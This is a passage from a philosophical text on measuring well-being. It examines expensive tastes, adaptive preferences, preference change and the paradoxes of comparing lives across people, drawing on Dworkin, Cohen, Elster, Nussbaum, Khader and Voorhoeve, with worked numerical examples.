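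Suppose also that Jack and Jill would rank any set of possible lives in the same order. We can then use the simple model of satisfaction from before, S = 5 + v − a, where v is how highly a person ranks their life and a is the level they aspire to. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each of them has €2,000 a month, and v rises by 1 for every extra €500.

| | Monthly income | v | a | S |
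|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | €2,000 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Jill | €2,000 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Jack after the transfer | €1,250 | 4.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Jill after the transfer | €2,750 | 7.5 | 7 | 5.5 |

If Jack and Jill both act on the ordering they share, they make the same choices from the same options, so their choices don't show that either is worse off. Judged by their life projects, they are equally well off, since they lead equally good lives by that ordering. Jill is worse off only by the satisfaction scores. To equalise those scores, an official would have to move €750 a month from Jack to Jill, and both would then agree that Jill had the better life.

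Changing the question might not solve the problem. Dworkin considers asking people how far their lives fall short of the best they can imagine. Jack might believe that with unlimited resources he could explain the origin of the universe, while Jill has no comparable dream. Jack would then seem worse off, although nothing in either life has changed. Dworkin concludes that we should ask what people can reasonably regret not having. But nobody can reasonably regret not having more than a fair share of resources, so an official would need to know what a fair share is before asking.

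The example would be different if Jill's standard made her miserable. Her misery would belong in ℓ, and both of them would presumably prefer a life without it. Dworkin rules this out by assuming they have equal enjoyment, but real people with very high standards may well suffer because of those standards.

### Different orderings on the same income

Cohen's example of Paul and Fred involves a real difference in what people want. Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul loves photography, which is expensive, and he hates fishing. To put invented numbers on it, let each have €200 a month for leisure, and let a day's fishing cost €10 and a day's photography €50. Fred fishes for 20 days and Paul takes photographs for 4. If we write each month as (days fishing, days of photography), then:

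Fred: (20, 0) P (0, 4)

Paul: (0, 4) P (20, 0)

Each could afford to spend the month as the other does, but prefers his own. Their resources are equal by Dworkin's "envy test", because neither would rather have the other's share. Their choices reveal how each ranks the two months, but not which of them is better off.

Suppose that Fred scores 8 and Paul scores 5. Paul's score may be lower because he is worse off. Cohen thinks that Paul's life is much less pleasant and may even have less meaning. But Paul could also have given a 5 because he has a high standard, as Jill does, and we cannot tell from the number alone which explanation is right.

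Their life projects do not settle the comparison either, at least if ℓ lists only days of fishing and photography, because each ranks his own month higher. If ℓ also includes how much time a person spends on something he loves, both might agree that Fred has the better month. This is a natural way to describe their lives, but it has to stop somewhere. If ℓ included how satisfied a person is with everything else in it, we would have brought Jill's high standard back in. (A comparison between people with different orderings needs a further rule. Equivalent income is one, and it makes two people equally well off if they have equal incomes and everything else is at the reference level, whatever their tastes.)

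Whether Paul or Fred has the expensive taste depends partly on which hobbies other people choose. Cohen supposes that fishing is cheap because many people fish, so manufacturers can make the equipment in large quantities. If photography became the popular hobby and the prices reversed, Fred would have the expensive taste, even though neither man had changed.

### Who should bear the cost of a taste?

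Rawls thought that people can take responsibility for their goals, and that those with modest tastes should not have to pay for other people's "lack of foresight or self-discipline". Cohen finds this hard to reconcile with Rawls's view of effort. Rawls does not want to reward people for working hard, because natural abilities and circumstances influence how hard they try, and we cannot tell how much of the effort is to their credit. But people are also only partly responsible for their tastes, so it is odd to make them bear the full cost of expensive tastes while denying them any reward for effort.

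Dworkin's answer depends on whether a person identifies with his taste. He treats tastes and ambitions as part of the person, and physical and mental powers as part of the person's circumstances. He would compensate people only for bad circumstances. As Decancq and colleagues summarise his view, nobody can sensibly identify with his preferences about how to live and also ask to be compensated for them as a kind of handicap.

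Dworkin makes an exception for cravings, which he regards as handicaps. A craving is a taste that a person would rather not have, because it interferes with his other aims and leaves him frustrated or in pain when he cannot satisfy it. A smoker's desire for cigarettes is a craving if he would rank a life without it higher, but an opera lover's taste is not a craving if opera is part of the life she thinks best.

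Arneson replies with the example of two equally poor tribes that both receive subsidies. One uses peyote in its religious ceremonies and the other uses an alcoholic drink made from a different cactus. If the price of peyote rises sharply, the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy without disowning its religion. Cohen makes the same point about a man who regrets that the music he loves is expensive to hear, but does not regret loving it. This seems a decisive objection to Dworkin's test as it stands, because a person can endorse a taste and still reasonably regard its price as bad luck.

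Cohen also suspects that Dworkin's exception for cravings really depends on whether the person chose them. Dworkin would probably be less sympathetic to a man who wishes he did not crave a certain kind of music if a wise teacher had warned him not to take it up. Some addicts never reflect enough to wish they were free of their addiction, but it would be unfair to refuse them help for that reason.

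Cohen would compensate people for disadvantages they did not choose, including expensive tastes they could not help having. He thinks Louis should pay for his claret because he trained himself to love it, but he would subsidise Paul's photography because Paul could not help loving it and hating fishing. He adds that Dworkin's view is inconsistent, because Dworkin would compensate someone whose favourite kind of work does not sell, but not someone whose favourite kind of leisure is expensive.

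Scanlon gives an example that raises a problem for Cohen's principle. A believer whose religion makes him feel guilty did not choose his upbringing, but it would be strange to compensate him for the guilt, since he thinks he ought to feel it. Cohen therefore adds the condition that the person would choose to be without the disadvantage. Admirers of Alban Berg's music meet this condition, since the price of a concert is not part of what they admire. A man whose god demands a monument because it is expensive fails to meet it, since the expense is part of what his god demands.

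It is hard to say exactly when people are responsible for their preferences. Arneson distinguishes two meanings of such responsibility. If it means that people's preferences came entirely from factors within their control, they are never responsible. If it means that they could now change their preferences with some sacrifice, they often are, but they may still be entitled to enough help that, by adapting, they could become as satisfied as other people. Arneson would give people equal opportunities for welfare, so that everyone who chose equally prudently could expect an equally good life, with allowances for people who are worse at making such choices or sticking to them.

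Cohen later changed his mind about chosen tastes. *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight, 2009) explains that he came to distinguish tastes that rest on a judgement of value from "brute" tastes that do not. One person may love Berg's music because she thinks it is great, while another may like plovers' eggs only because he grew up eating them. On Cohen's later view, people should receive compensation for expensive tastes that rest on judgement, even those they chose to develop, because it is unreasonable to expect them not to develop tastes they think worthwhile. The main expensive tastes that people still have to pay for themselves are brute tastes they chose to develop.

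Knight objects that the two kinds of chosen taste do not differ in any morally important way. The objection is understandable, because a person who sets out to acquire a brute taste presumably thinks that doing so is worthwhile. Under the new distinction, Louis could also get his claret if he trained his palate because he judged that fine wine deserves it.

Dworkin replied to both critics that their view either amounts to ordinary equality of welfare or depends on an incoherent idea of luck. If Paul is not responsible for loving photography because he never chose to, it is unclear why Louis is responsible for deciding to train his palate, since that decision came from ambitions he never chose either. Arneson concedes part of this. He says that equal opportunity for welfare is equivalent to equal welfare if hard determinism is true and nobody ever chooses freely. Cohen replies that choices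 can be more or less genuine. For example, the more a person knew about the costs of a taste when he acquired it, the less he can complain about them later. This gives officials some basis for judging such complaints, but it does not show that Louis chose the ambitions behind his choice.

### Choosing dearer or cheaper tastes

Kaplow notes that many who discuss expensive tastes never explain why anyone would want one. By definition, such a taste gives less satisfaction for the same money, so anyone who wanted satisfaction would try to develop cheap tastes. Even if a government kept everyone's welfare exactly equal, people would only be indifferent between the two. With partial compensation, they would still do better with cheap tastes. Compensation might make people less careful to avoid acquiring expensive tastes by accident, as insurance can make people less careful.

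Dworkin notes that people sometimes acquire tastes on a whim or by mistake, but he wants Louis to act deliberately and to be "trying to make his life a better life in some way". If so, Louis must care about something besides satisfaction. He may want to appreciate fine things even if it makes him less content. His satisfaction score falls, but he may rank his new life above his old one, and may have done so before he tasted any claret. If this ranking is informed and considered, he is better off by the standard of his own life project. This is a reason to doubt the second step of the argument against equality of welfare, at least if Louis's satisfaction score is the measure of his welfare.

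Otterholt, in *The Taste Approach*, thinks it striking that philosophers have spent decades asking whether to compensate people for expensive tastes and have hardly discussed helping them to develop cheaper ones. He writes

W = I / C,

where W is a person's well-being, I is income and C is the cost of the person's tastes. A government can raise W by raising I or by lowering C, and the second method need not use up more of the planet's resources. Layard, for example, would ban advertising to children to stop their wants from escalating. Otterholt acknowledges that this approach conflicts with the usual assumption in economics that people are the best judges of their own well-being.

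The formula treats Jill's standard and Paul's hobby as the same kind of thing. With satisfaction scores as W, Jill's C is 2,000 / 4 = €500 per point and Jack's is about €286. Suppose a course persuades Jill to expect no more from life than Jack does. Her score rises from 4 to 7 and her C falls to Jack's level, but she has the same life as before and ranks it no higher. If she also feels more cheerful, that is a real gain, though it may be much smaller than the three-point rise in her score.

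A course that taught Paul to love fishing would change his ordering. He could then spend 20 days a month on something he loved instead of 4. Whether this would be good for him by his present judgement depends on whether he would want to take the course. Cohen imagines offering a music lover a free and painless therapy that would rid him of his expensive taste. If the music lover accepts, Cohen thinks he should get the therapy, even if he is a little sorry to lose the taste. But Cohen might support a subsidised concert hall for people who turn the therapy down because they believe in the music.

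### Keeping the measure and giving up equality

Someone who thinks satisfaction is the right measure of well-being can accept most of what Dworkin says about Louis. She can say that Louis has made himself worse off and that nobody has to help him. She could aim for equal opportunities for satisfaction, or for the largest total satisfaction, instead of equal satisfaction. Kaplow points out that a government seeking the largest total would give people with expensive tastes less than others if extra money added less to their satisfaction. So when Dworkin's argument rests on the claim that others owe Louis nothing, it is an objection to equalising satisfaction but not to measuring well-being by it. The same difficulty arises for life projects, since a government that tried to fulfil everyone's life project to the same degree would owe a great deal to the man with the monument.

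Decancq and colleagues would not separate the two questions in this way. They define an adequate measure of well-being as one for which moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is always an improvement. Any good objection to equalising satisfaction is then also an objection to satisfaction as a measure. The definition is useful for designing policy. Taken strictly, though, it implies that a man who has gambled away his savings is not badly off if nobody owes him help, which is hard to believe if we want to know how his life is going.

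Jill's case counts against satisfaction as a measure, whatever one thinks about equality or responsibility. Even if strict parents drilled her high standard into her, so that it is not her fault, her life is still as good as Jack's by the ordering they share, and her score is still three points lower. A government that wanted only to maximise total satisfaction would also go wrong. It would treat talking Jill into a lower standard and raising her income by €1,500 a month as equally good for her, and she would disagree.

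Paul's case is much less damaging. If his standard is no higher than Fred's, his low score reflects the lack of something he wants. Nobody could have learned this from his unwillingness to swap places with Fred.

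## Adaptive preferences

People with expensive tastes can be dissatisfied although they have plenty, while people who have very little can be satisfied because they have stopped wanting what they cannot get. A government that judges their needs by what they want will then conclude that they need little more than they already have.

### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, calls preferences adaptive when people adjust them to the options available. His example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argues that this is a problem for anyone who judges welfare by preferences. On that view, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he does not want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is sure he cannot have them, so his opinion hardly justifies keeping them from him.

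The adjustment happens without the person noticing. In what Elster calls character planning, by contrast, someone sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change her wants, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Suppose a man fails to get a promotion. He might tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking about the facts. He might come to feel that the top job was never worth having, which is sour grapes. Or he might deliberately rearrange his life to enjoy the free time that the lesser job leaves him, which is character planning. Elster thinks character planning usually makes people value what they have more highly, whereas sour grapes makes them think less of what they lack. Sour grapes also tends to go too far, leaving people content with less than they could get.

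Contentment among the poor is convenient for the powerful, but Elster doubts that rulers can produce it on purpose. He explains this contentment by its benefit to the poor themselves, since constant frustration is very hard to live with.

An outsider can rarely observe how someone came to want something, so Elster looks for indirect tests. If a woman wants to do x, is free to do it, is also free not to, and knows all this, then a lack of alternatives did not shape her want (though something else disreputable may have). His other test compares her preferences under two sets of available options, F₁ and F₂. Let P₁ be her strict preferences when F₁ is available and P₂ her strict preferences when F₂ is. Then her preferences pass only if

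there are no x and y such that x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

Under Elster's test, a preference may fade into indifference, or emerge from it, but it must not reverse. The fox may lose interest in grapes, but if he used to prefer raspberries to strawberries, losing the grapes gives him no reason to switch. In another of Elster's examples, a free man would rather be free than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside, he would most like to be a guard, then free, then a prisoner. Freedom is no longer available, and he fails the test because he now prefers being a guard to being a prisoner. If he had only become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have credited him with truly Stoic self-control.

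Elster offers this test tentatively. It also requires two sets of options to compare, and many of the people that writers on this subject worry about have only ever had one set.

### Widows, a brick carrier and a battered wife

Sen worried about people who live with lifelong deprivation and take pleasure in "small mercies". He thought that beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives often suppress their discontent because they have to get on with surviving. He cited a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said that they were ill or in indifferent health. The widows had probably learned not to think of their own aches and exhaustion as worth mentioning, since it is hard to believe that their health was so much better.

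In 2000 Nussbaum described two Indian women who seemed resigned to how they were treated. Jayamma carried bricks on her head at a kiln in Kerala for about 45 years. Men there earned more for lighter work and could be promoted to moulding bricks, which women never were. Jayamma did not protest, because she thought things would always be this way. Vasanti, who lived in Gujarat, stayed for years with a husband who drank and beat her. She disliked the beatings, but seems to have thought women had to put up with them. She eventually left him, and a loan from an organisation of self-employed women later helped her support herself by sewing.

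Nussbaum would base a constitution on her universal list of capabilities, which includes bodily safety and some control over one's surroundings. She argues that a constitution based on adaptive preferences would guarantee women only what they had learned to expect.

### Adapted satisfaction and adapted orderings

These examples combine two kinds of adaptation that affect the measurement of well-being very differently. If Marta's warehouse abolishes the day shift, she might stop thinking about it and expect a little less from life. In the simple model of satisfaction, S = 5 + v − a, her aspiration level a then falls from 3 to 2 and her score rises from 8 to 9, although nothing in her life has improved. She would still judge the day shift better for her if it came back, so her satisfaction has adapted without any change in her ordering R.

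Alternatively, her ordering itself might adapt, so that she comes to believe working nights was better for her all along. If ℓ is her life on nights and ℓ′ her life on days, she used to hold ℓ′ P ℓ and now holds ℓ P ℓ′.

An official who relies on life projects can deal with adapted satisfaction by ignoring her satisfaction score of 9 and asking how she ranks the two lives. The cheerful colostomy patients who still wanted normal bowels gave this kind of answer. Sen's widows, if asked, might also have said they would prefer more strength and less pain. The question has to cover lives that are not currently available, because a woman who says she is managing well is describing only the life she leads.

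If R has adapted, her ranking will reflect her adapted judgement. The official will then conclude that Marta lost nothing when the day shift ended. Requiring a life project to be an *informed* judgement may not prevent this, because it is not obvious that Marta lacks any information.

Elster uses the Industrial Revolution to show what happens when people lose an adaptation of this kind. He compares Britain before industrialisation (x), the industrial society that followed (y), and a richer industrial society in which more people share the gains (z). He supposes that industrial society gave people new wants. The figures here are invented to fit his assumptions.

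| Average satisfaction | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pre-industrial wants | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| With industrial wants | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people have the society they want most, and their satisfaction is 7. Afterwards it is only 5, because they can now imagine a third society, z, which they do not have. Yet they would be miserable if they had to go back. Adding up satisfaction therefore implies that industrialisation was a mistake. Looking only at how people rank the three societies gives opposite verdicts depending on whether we use their old or new preferences.

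Elster rejects both results. He thinks that people gained autonomy when they stopped limiting their wants to what was available, and that this can matter more than a loss of satisfaction. He takes the new wants to be more autonomous because people want z, which they cannot get, so they do not merely want what is available. He concedes that some of the frustration may have come from inflated hopes of getting ahead, as it seems to have done among American soldiers, who were more frustrated about promotion in services where promotion was common. A utilitarian could dismiss that frustration as the product of false beliefs, and Elster sees no simple way to separate it from frustration caused by new wants.

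### How a preference arose, and what it is for

Elster defines adaptive preferences by how they formed, while other philosophers look mainly at what the person prefers. Nussbaum, for example, is concerned with preferences for going without something that everyone should have. In 2011 Serene Khader proposed a definition that uses both the preference's history and its content. She considers a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and we would expect it to change in better conditions.

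A rich man who fasts for religious reasons easily passes Elster's tests, because he knows he could eat and has deliberately trained his appetite. A definition based only on what he prefers would wrongly class his preference for hunger as adaptive. Nussbaum's definition avoids this mistake because her list consists of capabilities, and he is able to eat. But if he had entered a monastery at six and never seriously considered any other life, Elster would have some reason to suspect his preference. Nussbaum would have little, because he would still be able to leave and eat.

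Disability is harder for both kinds of definition. Many disabled people report that they are "fine, thank you", as Barnes (2009) puts it. Someone who loses the use of her legs and later says that she would not want it back looks much like the fox, because she lost an option and then stopped valuing it. But she may have changed her mind because she learned what the life is like. Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning by restoring the old situation and seeing whether the old preference returns, which nobody can do for most impairments.

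Elizabeth Barnes objects that people diagnose adaptive preferences selectively. A gay man may be glad to be gay, and a woman glad to be a woman, without having had a real alternative, and few would call their contentment a distortion. She argues that people treat disability differently because they already assume that it is bad. If so, they cannot defend that assumption by calling disabled people's contentment adaptive. Defining adaptive preferences in terms of flourishing has the same weakness, since anyone who counts walking as part of flourishing has already assumed that wheelchair users are worse off, before considering what they say about their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* notes that the assumption that disabled lives go badly has influenced decisions to deny infants life-saving treatment and to give disabled people lower priority in health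 care.

This seems a decisive objection to discounting the testimony of disabled people as a group. *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* (Stramondo 2021) argues that autonomy-based and well-being-based definitions of adaptive preferences would both reject such blanket claims, whichever side makes them. But some disabilities may still make some people worse off. A person can be glad of her life and still prefer one without chronic pain. The colostomy patients had a preference of this kind and other disabled people do not, so an official has to ask about the particular condition and person.

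A woman may defend a marriage in which her husband controls the money and decides when she can go out. If she has a degree, savings of her own and a sister who would take her in, she passes Elster's test of being free to do otherwise. If her parents married her off at fifteen and she has never handled money, she fails it, though she may defend the marriage in the same words. Nussbaum would ask whether each woman could still leave and support herself. Both approaches therefore treat the two women differently, which seems right. But neither measures how well each marriage suits the woman in it. The educated woman may have chosen badly, and the other may by luck have a husband she would have picked from many candidates.

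### Information, experience and autonomy

Supplying the information that a person lacks can sometimes repair an adapted ordering. A woman who thinks that every husband beats his wife, or that no court would protect her, may rank her marriage differently when she learns otherwise. But an adapted ordering can persist even when the person has no false beliefs. A woman may know that women in the next town have jobs and bank accounts, and still consider such lives shameful. Appealing to a fully informed adviser, as some theories do, only adds facts, and it is hard to name a fact that would change her mind.

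Experience can do more, because it shows people what a life is like. In 1975 Sen wrote about farm workers who are reluctant to move to the city for higher wages, and pointed out that an initial reluctance does not imply a permanent dislike. Elster asks what it would mean if such a worker moved and came to prefer the city. Perhaps he has learned something, or perhaps he has resigned himself to his new surroundings just as he had to his old ones. If he went back to the farm and still preferred the city, this would suggest learning. If his preference changed back as well, it would tell us only where he was living. (The test is not perfect, since an addict's preferences can also outlast the situation that produced them.)

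Elster would like governments to let people try out alternatives without committing themselves. Marta's trial month on the day shift would be a small example. But he thinks that people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would have "less substance as persons", even though they would choose better between town and country. Trials are also impossible for the decisions that matter most here, such as how Jayamma spent 45 years of her life or whether a woman who is now sixty got an education.

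A third proposal is to count only preferences that people formed autonomously. Elster admits that he cannot define an autonomous want. He can list processes that make a want non-autonomous, but he does not claim that any want free of them is autonomous. Another test could be whether a person still endorses her preference once she understands how she formed it. Many people would abandon a preference on learning that they hold it only because nothing else was available. But a woman who learned from infancy that obedience is a virtue may also approve of having learned it. We also cannot require values that owe nothing to circumstances, because nobody has such values. For example, a banker's daughter who wants a career also got that ambition from her surroundings.

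Together, the three repairs correct many adapted preferences, but someone who is informed, has tried alternatives and approves of her own upbringing may still have preferences that deprivation produced. Anyone measuring her well-being must then either accept those preferences or appeal to a standard of a good life that does not come from her.

### What happens when options widen

Experiments in India give some idea of how often this problem arises. A 1993 law reserved the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women. Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo and colleagues later surveyed 8,453 adolescents and their parents in 495 villages in West Bengal. Parents generally had higher ambitions for their sons than for their daughters, but this gap was 25% smaller in villages where women had held the post for two terms than in villages where it had never been reserved. The gap between boys' and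 girls' ambitions for themselves was also 32% smaller. Beaman and her colleagues found no sign that young women's job prospects had changed, and think girls and their parents were responding to the example of a woman in charge.

So part of the difference in ambitions reflected what people had seen women do. The difference began to narrow within about ten years, but most of it remained. A parent's ambition for a girl also combines what the parent thinks would be good for her with what seems possible for her, so these figures cannot show how much of the change was in anyone's preference ordering.

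Erica Field, Rohini Pande and colleagues changed women's own options more directly. They had some women's wages from a public works programme paid into the women's own bank accounts instead of their husbands', and taught the women to use the accounts. Three years later, these women held more liberal views about women working than women who had received only an account. This is closer to what the theory of adaptation predicts, since the women's opinions about work changed after they gained control over their earnings.

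But attitudes can also shift when options stay the same. Diva Dhar, Tarun Jain and Seema Jayachandran tested a programme in Indian schools that held classroom discussions about gender equality for two years. The discussions made pupils' attitudes more egalitarian by 0.18 standard deviations, equivalent to reversing 16% of the answers that favoured restricting women. The effect lasted for at least two more years. Perhaps the pupils had held their earlier views because they hadn't heard the case against them, rather than because they had adapted to a lack of options.

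Nobody in these experiments withdrew the new options to see whether the old attitudes would return, and it would be wrong to do so. The results therefore cannot distinguish learning from a second adaptation to better circumstances. They are, however, evidence against treating what deprived people say they want as fixed. In West Bengal, a survey taken before the women took office would have recorded lower parental ambitions for daughters than one taken a few years later.

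### Making the best of bad options

The philosopher Harriet Baber doubts that Nussbaum's examples involve distorted preferences. Jayamma preferred a badly paid job to no job, and keeping quiet to a futile protest, but she did not prefer low wages to high ones. Vasanti had to choose between being beaten but fed and being safe but destitute. She chose the first for a while, but she would certainly have preferred to be safe and fed. On this reading, a preference theory explains that both women were badly off because they were not living the lives they would have chosen if they had had better options.

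Khader also warns against "psychologizing the structural", in which outsiders see someone choosing the best of several bad options and suppose that she wants nothing better. A review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this as the first of three common mistakes.

Baber is probably right about many cases, including much of what Nussbaum says about Jayamma and Vasanti. Baber shows that people can have intact preference orderings and very poor options. The argument works less well for a woman who would turn down the better option if it were offered. Baber also replies that people who acquire a taste for bad conditions are still usually better off if they get what they like. That is true if the alternative is frustrating the adapted preference, but it leaves open whether the person would have had a better life if she had never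 adapted.

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, also responds to Khader's objection that preference theories oblige us to fulfil people's "deformed" wants. She argues that the objection rests on a questionable idea of what a preference is. If preferences are rankings, someone can strongly want the job she has and still rank many other lives above it. An aid agency that knew her whole ranking would have no reason to stop at giving her more of the same. This supports using R instead of a list of people's current wants, but again only if deprivation has not changed R.

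### Is adapting always a mistake?

The fable behind the title of Elster's *Sour grapes* can be read in the fox's favour. La Fontaine's version, quoted at the start of the book's chapter of the same name (2016 online edition), ends with the question of whether the fox's response was better than complaining. Donald Bruckner defends adaptation on similar grounds, arguing that many preferences that philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A woman who cannot have children and comes to love a life built around her work and her nieces has adapted her preferences to her options, and it would be perverse to tell her to go on wanting what she cannot have. Bruckner would separate worthy adaptive preferences from unworthy ones by the person's own appraisal of them.

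This is a better guide to what she should now pursue than to how well off she is. She may be wise to give up the wish for children and still have lost something. Because the appraisal is her own, it also will not help where deprivation has shaped the standards she uses. It does help with the fox, who would probably reject his dislike of grapes if he learned what caused it.

Dale Dorsey goes further and argues that adaptation by itself doesn't explain why a preference is a poor guide to a person's interests. Some adaptive preferences are good guides, and some preferences that never adapted to anything are poor ones, like those of Rawls's man who counts blades of grass. If a battered wife's preference for her marriage is a bad guide to her good, he thinks there must be some other reason, perhaps that the marriage is bad for her or that she knows too little about the alternatives. He argues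 that talk of adaptation distracts us from looking for that reason.

Dorsey's argument is persuasive against anyone who thinks that a preference's being adaptive settles whether it reflects the person's good. But adaptation can still matter as evidence. Suppose we know that a woman would have praised whichever marriage her parents arranged. Then we learn almost nothing about her marriage from her praise for it. We can discount her testimony without first deciding whether the marriage is bad for her, but we still need other evidence to find out whether she is badly off.

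### The insult of not being believed

Discounting someone's testimony about her own life has its own drawbacks. Critics of Nussbaum complain that Western writers too readily treat poor women in other countries as dupes, and Khader shares this concern, though she keeps the concept of adaptive preference. Another mistake she describes is misreading trade-offs that circumstances impose. A mother may stay with a violent man because she would otherwise lose her children. An outsider who looks only at her safety would think she is indifferent to her own good, when she is protecting the part of it that matters most to her. Outsiders also mistake unfamiliar ways of living well for failures to live well.

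Khader proposes that outsiders treat the diagnosis as a suspicion and discuss it with the person concerned. They may learn that they had misunderstood her, or she may come to see her situation differently. This is slower than a survey and much harder to carry out across a country, but it uses her own judgement. The need for such a discussion would not have been a good reason to leave Jayamma's wages unchanged until she objected to them.

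*Disability, Rationality, and Justice* (Begon 2020) distinguishes between preferences that are unreliable guides to a person's interests and preferences that are unreliable guides to what justice requires. Begon argues that calling a preference adaptive implies that the person is irrational only in the first case, which removes some of the insult from the term. Jayamma may have been right that resentment would only have made her days worse, but her acceptance of the pay gap is no evidence that the kiln's owner was treating her fairly. Her case is the reverse of the monument builder's, since others owed her more than she asked for. An official therefore does not need to question her account of her own life to decide on equal pay, though he does need to consider it more carefully to assess how well her life has gone.

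### Which ordering judges the change?

The discussion so far has assumed that something is wrong with how a person's preference ordering changed. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve shows that a problem remains even when nothing is wrong with how it changed. He sets aside coercion, oppression and unduly narrow options, and assumes that people have all the relevant information and reason perfectly. Their preferences can still change as they grow older or make new friends, and they care which preferences they have.

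Voorhoeve's example is a struggling artist who could go to business school. If he does, he will become a successful banker who loves banking and sees no value in art. Voorhoeve distinguishes the artist's limited preferences, which rank situations while his values stay the same, from his extended preferences, which also rank having different values. In the notation used here, limited preferences rank lives ℓ, and extended preferences rank pairs (ℓ, R). A committed artist wants to go on caring about art as well as to succeed at it, just as a good friend wants to go on caring about a friend. Someone who cared only about how easily he could satisfy his preferences, and would swap them at any time for ones that are easier to satisfy, could not be committed to anything.

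Voorhoeve measures how well each outcome satisfies a set of extended preferences on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. An outcome scores 0.8 if the person is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst.

| | Judged with the artist's values | Judged with the banker's values |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist who loves art | 0.8 | |
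| Successful banker who loves banking | 0.3 | 1 |

One could judge each life by the values the artist would have while living it. By this measure, business school raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* takes a similar position. But this method gives no weight to his wish to keep his values. If a banker's wishes are easier to satisfy, it counts whatever helps him stay an artist as bad for him, a conclusion that would appal him. Taken to its limit, it would favour giving everyone whichever preferences are easiest to fulfil.

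One could instead judge both lives by the values he has now, in which case becoming a banker lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But if he becomes one anyway and is delighted, this method still judges him by ideals that no longer mean anything to him, and implies that he would be better off with his old values back. Averaging the two sets of values, weighted by how long he holds each, does not help much. If he was an artist for 30 years and has been a banker for 10, the average could imply that evening classes in art appreciation would do him good, even though he sees no point in them.

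Only a change in extended preferences causes this problem. If a woman who cares only about pleasure stops liking fish and starts liking steak, we can still compare her dinners by how much she enjoys them, because that standard has not changed.

Voorhoeve concludes that no measure based on preferences can fully respect each person's own view of their good. He suggests using a public list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure, wealth, time with family and friends, and success in one's main projects. The list would also include whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. He answers the familiar objection that fixed weights override people's own judgements by arguing that preference measures also do so as soon as values change.

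His argument shows that a life project cannot settle every comparison within a single life, but it is less clear that we therefore need a list with the same weights for everyone. An official could rely on the comparisons where the earlier and later orderings agree, and leave the others open. The artist and the banker he might become would both rather be healthy than ill, and both would rather succeed at what they do than fail. They disagree about whether he should have gone to business school, and if neither set of values is mistaken, there may be no fact about which choice was better for him. This method is less helpful to a woman whose ordering adapted in early childhood, because she has no earlier ordering to compare it with.

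## Comparing the well-being of people with different life projects

The struggling artist and the banker he might become disagree about which of their lives is better. Two different people can disagree in the same way, and an official who has to decide which of them is worse off despite their disagreement needs a rule for comparing lives that people rank differently. Two natural requirements for such a rule contradict each other, so the official has to weaken one of them.

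### Three principles

Decancq and colleagues state three principles for comparing people described by (ℓ, R, S). Here S is a person's whole way of scoring lives, including the standard she uses.

The personal-preference principle is about one person. If she ranks one life above another, she is better off leading the first:

if ℓ P ℓ′, then (ℓ, R, S) is better than (ℓ′, R, S).

The same-preference principle extends this to two people who share an ordering but may score their lives differently:

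if ℓ P ℓ′, then (ℓ, R, S) is better than (ℓ′, R, S′).

The dominance principle covers people with different orderings. Whoever has more of everything is better off:

if ℓ contains more than ℓ′ in every dimension, then (ℓ, R, S) is better than (ℓ′, R′, S′).

Satisfaction scores meet the first principle as long as each person gives higher scores to lives she ranks higher, but they violate the second. After the transfer that equalised Jack's and Jill's scores at 5.5, both agreed that Jill had the better life, but a measure based on scores treats them as equally well off. The same problem arises whenever S(ℓ) = S′(ℓ′) although ℓ P ℓ′, as with the Icelander and the Sierra Leonean.

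### More of everything

No measure can satisfy both the first and third principles, though each looks harmless. Suppose lives differ only in income and health, which we measure in points and write as (income, health). Ida values a point of health four times as much as a point of income, and Jon has the reverse weights.

| Life | Ida: income + 4 × health | Jon: 4 × income + health |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | 14 | 26 |
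| (1, 5) | 21 | 9 |
| (5, 1) | 9 | 21 |
| (2, 6) | 26 | 14 |

Each column represents only one person's ranking, so it would be meaningless to compare Ida's 14 with Jon's 21. The two principles imply four comparisons:

1. Ida is better off with (1, 5) than with (6, 2), because she prefers it.
2. Ida with (6, 2) is better off than Jon with (5, 1), because she has more income and more health.
3. Jon is better off with (5, 1) than with (2, 6), because he prefers it.
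4. Jon with (2, 6) is better off than Ida with (1, 5), because he has more of both.

Together these imply that Ida with (1, 5) is better off than Ida with (1, 5), which is impossible.

Fleurbaey (2006) proves in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* that this problem arises whenever two people rank a pair of lives differently, whatever the numbers. Small changes to those two lives are enough to produce a circle like this one.

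Sen hoped to avoid such trouble by ranking two people only when every reasonable weighting of the dimensions gives the same result. But steps 2 and 4 hold whenever income and health both have positive weight, so they are among the few comparisons his method makes. *The indexing impasse* (Brun and Tungodden, 1998) shows that his method conflicts with respecting people's preferences unless everyone has the same preference ordering.

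One can reject step 2 without contradicting Ida or Jon. Both rank (6, 2) above (5, 1), but they agree only about the two lists. Jon would gladly exchange his (5, 1) for (6, 2), which he would then judge by his own ordering. It does not follow that Ida, who cares mostly about health, is doing better on (6, 2) than he is on (5, 1). The Icelander and the Sierra Leonean share an ordering, so this problem does not arise for them.

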